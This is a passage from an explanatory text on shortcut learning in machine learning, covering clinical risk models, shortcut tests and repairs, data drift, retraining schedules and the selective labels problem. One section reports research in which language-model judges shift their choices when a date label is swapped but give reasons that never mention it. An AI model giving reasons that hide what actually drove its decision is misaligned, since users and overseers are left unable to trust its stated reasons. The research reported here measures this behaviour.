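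According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from inside the project, the team took the rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that made them low-risk.

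The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive early treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma error, because they could change the weight by hand.

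Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

An expert can inspect each curve, then redraw or delete it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate on this dataset. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. Deleting the asthma curve might therefore only partly fix the problem, since some asthmatic patients will also have a record of lung disease.

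A test at another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma rule, because other hospitals also give asthmatic patients special care. The rule predicts the recorded deaths correctly, but it becomes a shortcut only when hospitals use the model to decide who receives that care.

### Tests and their blind spots

The most direct test measures accuracy separately for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. Suppose a model reads 10,000 X-rays from hospitals A and B, and nearly all the pneumonia cases come from A:

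| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| No pneumonia, hospital B | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| No pneumonia, hospital A | 250 | 120 | 48% |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 250 | 70 | 28% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The model's average accuracy is 95%, and its worst-group accuracy is 28%. It would be right 68% of the time at a hospital where the four groups were equally common. A rule that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone from A and nobody from B would also score 95% on these X-rays, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

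This test works only if someone already suspects the shortcut and has recorded it for every test case. It also needs enough minority cases. With 250 of them, the 28% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, but with two, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A swap test changes only the suspected cue in an input and checks whether the prediction changes. It can find shortcuts too rare to affect group accuracy. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes adding a small pattern to test pictures and counting how often this clearly raised the predicted probability of the class paired with that pattern in training. The networks had learned the link from one to three examples in training sets of 50,000 or more.

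The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that choosing what to change generally takes expertise in the subject. The tester must also change the cue without changing anything else, which is hard when most regions of an X-ray carry traces of the hospital. The lender from the earlier example could easily change the hour on an application. But if other columns carry the same information, an unchanged prediction does not prove that the model ignores that information. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of the work by having language models write the altered versions.

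Testing at another site can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but it requires labelled cases from a place where the shortcut fails, and a drop in performance does not identify the cause. One site may not be enough. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on NIH data alone, its AUC fell from 0.750 on new NIH X-rays to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, but the drop to 0.725 in Indiana was within the margin of error. Some shortcuts also exist at every site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It would do well on treated patients at any hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

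Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose shares add up to the score and are shown as a heatmap of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains why heatmaps can mislead. The heatmap of a picture that lacks the shortcut cue may look reasonable, so a viewer might have to examine many heatmaps to notice the shortcut. A heatmap also shows which pixels influenced the output but not which feature of those pixels mattered. A colour cast, for example, covers the same pixels as the tissue beneath it, so a heatmap can't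 show which of the two the model used. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the more general concern that such methods may not reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already know about.

A statistical comparison can replace some of this visual judgement. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the model being tested with a second model trained to recognise a sensitive attribute such as sex. Each model ranks the regions of a picture by importance, and similar rankings suggest that the tested model uses the attribute. The tester still has to name the attribute beforehand.

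Other researchers score individual neurons by how much they depend on a shortcut. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortcuts are only partly separate from other features inside a network, and that the degree of separation varies with the type of network. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the shortcut and the core feature were learned by different neurons. The separation is less clean in real networks, so switching off the neurons that respond to a shortcut may also damage useful features.

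### Language models as judges

Shortcuts seem easier to test for in a language model because it can explain its decisions. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts.

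Swapping the dates on two factual answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first by 30 percentage points, though the date never appeared in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Labels naming the source had smaller effects, such as 6 points for GPT-4o on factual answers. The models favoured answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, and answers attributed to people over those attributed to language models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an earlier test with the same kinds of label.

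Using the date to judge factual answers is not purely a shortcut, because an explanation from 1950 may well be outdated. The date is a poor guide to a story's quality, yet the models' stated reasons mentioned it even less often for stories. All six models were released in 2024 or 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. Even so, an employer who uses a language model to compare job applications should not rely on its stated reasons to find shortcuts. A swap test is safer and only requires querying the model.

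### What each repair assumes

Once developers know the shortcut, the simplest fix is to weight each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In the earlier case of 950 majority and 50 minority examples, each minority example would count 19 times as much as a majority one. The effects of the examples that favor the shortcut and those that oppose it then cancel out from the start of training.

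The lender's four groups are night defaults, night repayments, day defaults and day repayments. With equal weight on each group, defaults are as common by day as by night, and the weight w in the model that uses only the hour falls from 1.19 to 0. The model then predicts a 50% risk for everyone, so the lender would have to rescale its predictions before applying the 10% cut-off. The method assumes that someone has correctly identified the shortcut. If the German furniture shop used this method, it might discard a useful feature.

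Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, giving more to groups with a high loss. Its aim is to minimise

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

This method requires a group label for every training example, and it works only if progress on the minority examples carries over to new ones. Large networks can memorise the minority examples instead, so developers combine the method with a strong penalty on large weights and stop training early.

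Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training examples. Developers train a weaker model first, then train a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT relies on those mistakes being mostly the examples on which the shortcut fails, which is plausible for photographs but doubtful for loans. The lender's model never predicts a risk above 12%, so if the lender counts any risk below 50% as a prediction of repayment, the mistakes are exactly the 600 defaults. Giving these extra weight raises the odds of default by the same factor at night and by day, so w stays at 1.19.

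Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Ideally, these examples were not used to train the network. DFR assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core feature and that the last layer gives it too little weight. Logistic regression has only a last layer, so applying DFR to it is the same as retraining it on balanced data.

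Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compared these repairs on four sets of pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Balanced groups | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
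| JTT | 86.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| DFR | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Selected 10% of examples | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The last row is the paper's method. It trains one model to exaggerate the shortcut and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained, then uses both to choose a tenth of the training examples. Training on a random tenth of Waterbirds gave only 62.2%, so the gain came from the choice of examples. Several of the other figures come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little. Repairs can also lower average accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 98.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with Group DRO.

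### Repairs when exceptions are scarce

Developers often have only a handful of examples that contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender recreated this situation with five image datasets, four of them in two versions. Each version had 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, which developers use to choose between candidate models. A minority group had 8 of the training pictures and 2 of the validation pictures. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions and had at least 93 training pictures in every group.

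One task was detecting cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. In the version where each hospital supplied 98% of one class, an ordinary network reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation set. On a test set with equal groups, it scored 55.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

The study also covered three newer repairs that use attribution or altered pictures. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes the component along it. This works only while the earlier layers stay frozen, because training them further can bring the shortcut back in another form. RR-ClArC keeps the component but trains the network to be less sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher selects those whose true class has not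 changed, and these are added to the training data with their correct labels.

These are some of the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, when the researchers supplied the true groups to every method that needs them:

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Tissue slides, both classes skewed | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
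| Tissue slides, one class skewed | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Hair colour, both classes skewed | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average across groups on six of the nine dataset versions, but it lowered the worst group's result on one version of the tissue slides, and the researchers could not find out why. DFR usually did little because the networks had already memorised the 32 pictures available for refitting. It worked much better on the follicles, where it had 372 pictures.

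The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a model trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. Bender is also one of the method's developers. DFR had no fresh examples, and Group DRO started from an already biased network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable. A model that is right on 28% of minority cases will classify two minority validation cases correctly about 8% of the time. Among 20 such models, there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one gets both right, if their errors are independent. Delzer and Bender found that a search over many settings often picked a model that did well on validation and poorly on the test. Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they have fewer settings to search.

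Finding the groups automatically was even harder. The researchers used SpRAy, a method that sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person can look for different decision strategies. It gave no usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions. For another version, only 6 of the 30 pictures it assigned to one minority group belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern, such as a black bar across some tissue slides, which could be an unplanned shortcut. Although the researchers knew what they were looking for, they had to draw most of the clusters by hand. They studied only pictures, one type of network and one shortcut at a time, so their ranking of methods may not hold for loan or benefit data.

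### Larger models and datasets

Shortcuts can persist as models and datasets grow, although more data does help in one way, because a model cannot easily memorise many exceptions. The follicle results fit this, as does the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes the minority group is small.

Large models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns from real images, and even the best models often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but lowered their overall performance. Fazla and Hashemi give examples from Waterbirds in which CLIP, a general-purpose image model, rates two pictures as similar mainly because they share a background, although the birds look quite different. Newer models have since surpassed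 those in both studies, so these results don't show how often the newest models make such errors.

How the data were collected matters as much as their quantity. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines large robot datasets that combine many smaller ones, each recorded in its own setting. If the settings do not overlap and each varies little, the robot can identify its task from the background. The analysis predicts that this shortcut weakens when each smaller dataset is more varied or when the datasets overlap.

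Adding data from a second hospital gave the network a new shortcut, and its score at the two training hospitals rose far above its score in Indiana. The pooled network still scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on data from only one hospital (0.725 and 0.756), although the margins of error overlap. Pooling may have improved the network while making its score at the training hospitals less trustworthy.

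With a hundred times as many loans from the campaign months, the lender would only measure the same misleading default rates more precisely.

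## How new training data change which correlations a model uses

More data of the same kind cannot remove the lender's shortcut, but they can remove a shortcut that predicts the label less well than the core feature and that a model uses only because it is easier to learn. If the link between a feature and the label has changed in the new data, the result depends on how developers combine the new data with the old.

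### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the effect of quantity with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a form of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples whose features they already have. A sender could first describe a model and then send only the information that the model's predictions fail to supply. Leaving out the part that is the same for every model, the expected length of the message in bits is

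total cost = L + N × e

where L is the length of the model's description and e is its average excess error, meaning the extra bits it needs per label compared with the best possible predictions. A label to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂(p) bits, which is the logistic loss in different units. Marty and colleagues propose that training tends to produce the model with the lowest total cost. The sender pays L once but e for every example, so a complicated, accurate model becomes worthwhile only when there are enough examples.

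Suppose there are three candidate models. The first uses a shortcut, takes 200 bits to describe, and has an excess error of 0.10 bits per example. The second uses the core feature, takes 2,000 bits to describe, and has an excess error of 0.01 bits per example. The third uses cues specific to the sites that supplied the data, such as each branch's paperwork habits, takes 10,000 bits to describe, and has no excess error.

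| Examples | Shortcut | Core feature | Site-specific cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | **700** | 2,050 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | **2,200** | **2,200** | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | **3,000** | 10,000 |
| 800,000 | 80,200 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 2,000,000 | 200,200 | 22,000 | **10,000** |

The totals for the shortcut and the core feature are equal when 200 + 0.10N = 2,000 + 0.01N, which gives N = 20,000. The totals for the core feature and the site-specific cues are equal when 2,000 + 0.01N = 10,000, which gives N = 800,000. The model therefore drops the first shortcut above 20,000 examples and starts using the site-specific cues, another shortcut, above 800,000. These cues make it more accurate at the sites in its training data but less reliable at a new one.

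If these thresholds applied to the lender, which starts with 10,000 loans and adds 1,000 a month, it would reach the first after ten months and the second after about 66 years. An organisation that added 100,000 cases a month would pass the second within eight months. A lender that always retrained on only its latest 10,000 loans would reach neither.

The thresholds depend on the data. If the shortcut were more reliable, with an excess error of 0.04, the model would need 60,000 examples before it switched to the core feature. Data from more varied settings usually make a shortcut less reliable, which lowers the threshold. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining (earlier training on other data) also lowers it, because the network has already learned part of what the core feature requires. If pretraining halved the core feature's description to 1,000 bits, the model would switch at about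 8,900 examples.

The lender's model keeps the hour because the weight on it soon saves more bits than it takes to encode. By a standard estimate, encoding one extra weight takes half the base-2 logarithm of N bits, where N is the number of loans, or about 7 bits for 10,000 loans. In the model that used only the hour, this weight saved 0.013 bits per loan, or about 134 bits in all. It would have been worth including after roughly 300 loans.

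To test the theory, Marty and colleagues estimated L by training networks on larger and larger samples. They recorded how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did, then added up these differences. For example, if the loss averages 0.2 bits above its final level for the first 1,000 examples and then settles, L is 200 bits. By this definition, a model is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

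In one study, neural networks learned to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 and above. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two groups. The colour that marked the higher digits in one group marked the lower digits in the other. In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same group, so colour alone predicted the right answer for 75% of the images, while the digit itself predicted it for all of them. The networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit when they had more.

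In another experiment, the digit was less reliable, matching the label in only 85% of images. The two groups were the same size, so colour alone did not help predict the label. Each image also had one of 100 random patterns in its last column of pixels, with 50 patterns for each group. A network that memorised which group each pattern belonged to could combine pattern and colour to predict every label. The networks relied on the digit when the training set was of intermediate size and switched to the patterns when it was large.

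Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually because a network can use two features at once, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The predictions depend partly on estimates of each L, which the researchers made by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative. So their result is that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. They tested this only on small networks and simple pictures because each estimate requires many training runs. Features on a loan application overlap more than colours and digits do, and most predict default only weakly.

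### When the link changes

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relationship between features and labels. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) separates covariate drift, a change in the distribution of the features p(x), from concept drift, a change in the relationship p(y | x). *When to Retrain* (2026) divides concept drift by timing. It may be abrupt, as when a fraud pattern changes overnight, or gradual, as when customers' preferences shift over several weeks. It may also be recurring, as with a seasonal effect, where the relationship alternates between two states.

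When the lender's marketing campaign ends, the default rate among night-time applicants drops from 12% to 4%, which is an abrupt concept drift. This classification depends on which columns the lender keeps. If the lender had recorded which applicants came through the campaign, the default rate of campaign customers might have stayed the same, and only their share of applications would have changed. The same event would then count as covariate drift.

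Suppose the original 10,000 loans arrived evenly over ten months, and that afterwards the lender learns 1,000 new outcomes a month, 250 of them for night-time applications. Suppose also that it learns the outcome of every application, even one its model would refuse, so that its own decisions do not affect the data. The table shows the risk of default, in per cent, that the model using only the hour would predict at night:

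| Months of new outcomes | Frozen model | All data | Latest 10,000 loans | Latest 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With a cut-off of 10%, a lender using the frozen model refuses night-time applicants indefinitely. Retraining on the latest 10,000 loans ends the refusals after three months, and cumulative retraining, which uses all data so far, ends them after four. But the cumulative model still overstates the risk by a quarter after almost six years. Borrowers also take time to default, which adds to every figure in the table.

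The last column shows the expected result, so it makes the latest month look better than it is. Each month's prediction is based on only about ten night-time defaults. For a group with 50 loans a month and a true default rate of 4%, the recorded rate would reach 10% by chance in about one month in twenty, and the lender would then refuse the whole group.

Recurring drift changes the comparison. If the campaign returned after ten months, night-time borrowers would again default at 12%. The model fitted to the latest 10,000 loans would predict 4% and the cumulative model 8%, so the lender would accept them with either model. It would refuse them only if it used the frozen model, and then only by luck.

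### Drift in deployed and simulated systems

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that estimates a patient's chance of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed this score over five years and more than 27 million observations in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Developers had fitted it by logistic regression to records from 2016, and the researchers applied the original weights to each later year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores, which corresponded to 18,288 more false alarms. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the changes in the features came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

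The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, and this can account for nearly all of the decline. If the top tenth had still contained 48.4% of the patients who died or entered hospital, as it did in the first year, the lower base rate alone would have reduced 18.3% to about 14.4%. The actual share in the last year was 47.8%, so the decline need not mean that the model had become much worse at identifying patients at risk. The lower base rate may also explain why refitting the model without the features that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

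*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a similar effect. One measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.881 in the first month of testing and 0.777 over the whole year. The share of claims that insurers denied was 44.8% in the first month and 33.0% over the year. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

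The AUC can miss drift too, because it measures only how well a model ranks cases. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, but the average error in the number of beds it predicted each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A lender with a fixed cut-off of 10% is vulnerable to the same problem, because its decisions depend on the level of predicted risk as well as how applicants rank.

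Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, found a larger change at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. They used the first of six years of records for training and the other five to simulate deployment. The frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 beds to 1.8. The link between the features and admission had changed, particularly for triage priority and the patient's main complaint. The frozen model increasingly predicted too few admissions.

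### What further training carries over

A model retrained from scratch can relearn an old shortcut only from the data, but a model that is trained further can also retain it in its weights. This matters little for the lender's logistic regression, because its loss has a single lowest point. Training it long enough on the latest 1,000 loans gives the same result as fitting a new model to them, and shorter training gives a result between 12% and 4%. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the starting weights can influence which one training reaches.

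*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) tested whether a network carries a shortcut from one task to the next. The researchers divided 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes. In a biased task, most images (up to 99%) in five classes were in colour, and most in the other five were grey. To measure the network's reliance on colour, the researchers switched correctly classified images between colour and grey and counted how many it then got wrong.

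After a biased first task, the network relied more on colour in an unbiased second task than it did after an unbiased first task. This happened even with ordinary further training, and the effect was usually stronger with methods that protect what a network has already learned, such as penalising changes to the old model or mixing stored examples into the new data. These methods reduce forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training, but they also preserve shortcuts.

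In a sequence of ten tasks where only the first was biased, the shortcut still affected the tenth. Biases also accumulated. In a sequence of five tasks, the network relied more on colour in the unbiased fifth task when more of the first four were biased. Training on a biased second task also made the network rely more on colour in the first. This backward effect was stronger with methods that let the network change freely, so a developer who adjusts how strongly a model retains its old weights partly trades the transfer of bias in one direction for transfer in the other.

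These tasks differ from a lender's updates because each one introduced new classes, while a lender predicts default every time. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues that comes closest to a lender's case, the network always had to tell young faces from old ones in celebrity portraits, and gender was the shortcut. Ordinary further training did not carry the bias from the first task into the second, although methods that protect earlier learning tended to. A lender that simply continues gradient descent may therefore inherit less bias than the experiments with colour suggest.

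Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Deep Feature Reweighting that takes its balanced examples from a small store built up over the sequence of tasks. On the colour tasks, when this was added to one method that protects earlier learning, the network got 16.8% of images wrong after the switch, down from 28.0%, and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 66.9%. On the portraits, the share of images it got wrong after the switch fell by less, and accuracy dropped slightly. The repair still needs group labels, and the network's earlier layers may remain biased.

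A model can keep relying on one kind of shortcut even when no particular version of it lasts, because each new batch of training data can supply another. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, added a small coloured square to photographs of vehicles and animals. In each of ten successive tasks, one colour marked one class and another colour marked the other, and both colours changed with the next task. The test photographs had no squares. When every training image had a square, the average accuracy of the methods was below 70%, against 96.73% for a network trained on photographs without squares.

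The networks sometimes found a good solution during the sequence and then lost it. When squares appeared in 75% of the images or fewer, the best methods were ordinary further training and replay, which mixes stored examples into each new batch. When squares appeared in every image, the penalty on squared scores that Pezeshki and colleagues designed to counter gradient starvation did clearly better than replay alone. Starting from a network already trained on other photographs largely solved the problem, though Lesort notes that this might not work for cues subtler than simple coloured squares.

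Lesort also describes "local spurious features", which predict the label within one batch but not across all batches. Suppose most borrowers who default in one month live in the same town, because a factory there has closed. A model trained only on that month would probably use the town to predict default, even though the correlation is temporary. Lesort tested the idea by training a classifier on one group of classes at a time, then freezing that group's weights so that the classifier could not forget anything. It did well when choosing within a group but much worse when choosing among all the classes. Choosing among all the classes is harder, but a control method that did not select features lost much less accuracy. Developers may therefore mistake some poor feature selection for forgetting.

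The old weights can also help with the new task. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose the Einstellung Rigidity Index, named after a psychological term for a habit that blocks a better solution. It compares a previously trained network with one trained from scratch on the new task. Its three parts measure how much sooner or later the previously trained network reaches a given accuracy, how far its final accuracy falls short of the other network's, and how much more it depends on the suspected shortcut.

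Their networks first learned eight broad categories of photographs without any added shortcut. They then learned four new categories, and every image in two of these had a magenta patch in one corner. The table gives accuracy on those two categories, in per cent, with the patch visible and with a black square covering it:

| Training | Patch visible | Patch covered |
|---|---|---|
| New categories only, from scratch | 62.8 | 60.8 |
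| Ordinary further training | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| Further training with a penalty on changing important weights | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| Further training with stored examples | 60.1 | 67.6 |

The network trained from scratch did slightly better with the patch, though the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The networks with earlier training did better without the patch, so they had not come to depend on it as a shortcut. On the two new categories without patches, ordinary further training reached 79.3%, compared with 70.6% for training from scratch. The earlier data contained no patch, so the experiment did not test whether a network would inherit a shortcut. The results suggest that earlier training on clean data can make a network less likely to learn a new one.

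### All past data or only the latest

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four retraining schedules on medical records. The records came from four datasets, with 496 patients under 20 who had type 1 diabetes and about 11,300 weekly observations. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. The researchers divided each dataset into six batches in order of time, with each patient in only one batch. The first schedule never retrained the model, the second retrained it on all earlier batches, the third on only the latest batch, and the fourth on a random selection from all earlier batches. The third and fourth schedules used the same amount of data on average.

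The table gives the AUC, the statistical parity gap for four pairs of groups, and arbitrariness. The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a positive decision, here a prediction of high risk. Arbitrariness is how often models fitted to different random samples of the same training data disagree about a case. A range in a cell means that the average varied with the pair of groups under study.

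| Training data | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only | 0.59–0.62 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random selection | 0.64–0.65 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07–0.08 |

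The random selection gave a higher AUC than the latest batch, although the two were about the same size. The advantage must therefore come from mixing periods and patients rather than from the amount of data. Using all batches did not raise the AUC further but made the predictions less arbitrary. Retraining on the latest batch was hardly more accurate than never retraining.

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age, where the gap was 0.18 with the latest batch and 0.12 with all batches. They don't support it for sex, where the latest batch gave the smallest gap of the four schedules. Each dataset had about 124 patients, so a batch contained only around 20, and a model fitted to so few patients will vary a good deal by chance.

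In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. They trained a neural network on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict deaths in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use until August 2020. Updating the network on the previous 60 days of data worked best, and training for longer led to forgetting and overfitting. Updating when a statistical test detected a shift in the data also worked better than updating at fixed intervals.

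Several differences could explain the disagreement. Two months of data from seven hospitals cover far more patients than one diabetes batch, and the pandemic changed hospital care abruptly. Subasri and colleagues also updated an existing network, so data from earlier years still influenced the model through its weights. In the diabetes study, a model fitted to the latest batch retained nothing learned from earlier patients.

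Whether old data improve an estimate depends on both the number of new cases and the size of the change. After the lender's first month of new outcomes, an estimate of the night-time default rate from the latest 250 loans has a typical chance error of 1.2 percentage points. The estimate from all 2,750 night-time loans is 11.3%, which is 7.3 points too high, so including the old loans makes the estimate worse. If the true rate had fallen only from 12% to 11%, the estimate from the latest month would have a typical error of 2.0 points and the estimate from all the loans about 1.1, because the old loans would be only slightly misleading and there would be many more of them.

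The most recent data are not always the best to train on. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that predicted deaths in Hong Kong hospitals in 2018, each trained on data from a single earlier year. The 2008 model had the lowest AUC (0.852), but the 2013 model (0.881) did slightly better than the 2017 model (0.878). *Adaptive Learning Strategies for AoA-Based Outdoor Localization* (2026) found that, for a system that locates radio devices, cumulative retraining was more accurate and steadier than training on the latest tenth of the data.

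At the children's hospital in Perth, more frequent retraining generally reduced error. The average daily error over five years was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between weekly and monthly retraining, and monthly retraining took a quarter as much computing. Retraining every two years gave an error of 3.9 beds, slightly better than every year, perhaps because of the timing of the updates.

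Updating helps most when the link between features and outcome has changed, as it had in Perth, and when there are enough new outcomes to measure the change. The veterans' score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so an update in those years would have had little to correct and could still have introduced a new shortcut. If the lender had fitted its model before the campaign and frozen it, the loans from the campaign would not have affected the weight on the hour. Monthly updates would have increased that weight while the campaign ran, and then taken months to reverse the increase.

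## How a system's own decisions shape the data it learns from next

The lender's marketing campaign began and ended for reasons unrelated to its model, but other changes in the data come from the model's own decisions. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions affect the data that developers use to train its next version. Refusing loans is enough to start one, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records therefore contain outcomes only for the people it accepted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

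### Outcomes the lender never sees

The earlier comparison of retraining schedules assumed that the lender learned the outcome of every application, and retraining then ended the refusals of night-time applicants within four months. Suppose instead that the lender learns outcomes only for the loans it makes. Its first model predicts a 12% risk at night and its cut-off is 10%, so it makes no night-time loans at all and collects 750 daytime outcomes a month. What happens next depends on how it updates the model:

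- **Retraining on all data.** The records still show 300 defaults among 2,500 night-time loans. The prediction stays at 12% and the refusals never end.
- **Retraining on the latest 10,000 loans.** The last campaign loans take more than 13 months to leave the window, and until then the night-time rate stays at 12%. After that the data contain no night-time loans and cannot determine the weight on the hour. If training starts with that weight at zero, it stays there, and the lender begins to accept night-time applicants again by accident.
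- **Further training.** Without night-time loans, the slope of the loss for this weight is zero, so the weight stays at 1.19.

A lender can correct a model that wrongly rates a group as safe, because it makes the loans and sees the defaults. If the model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender rejects applicants from that group and doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. A small group may therefore be denied loans long after a single unlucky month.

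Test data have the same gap because they usually come from the decision system that people are trying to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. A random sample of the lender's recent loans would contain only daytime borrowers, so the model could predict their defaults perfectly and still be wrong about everyone it turned away.

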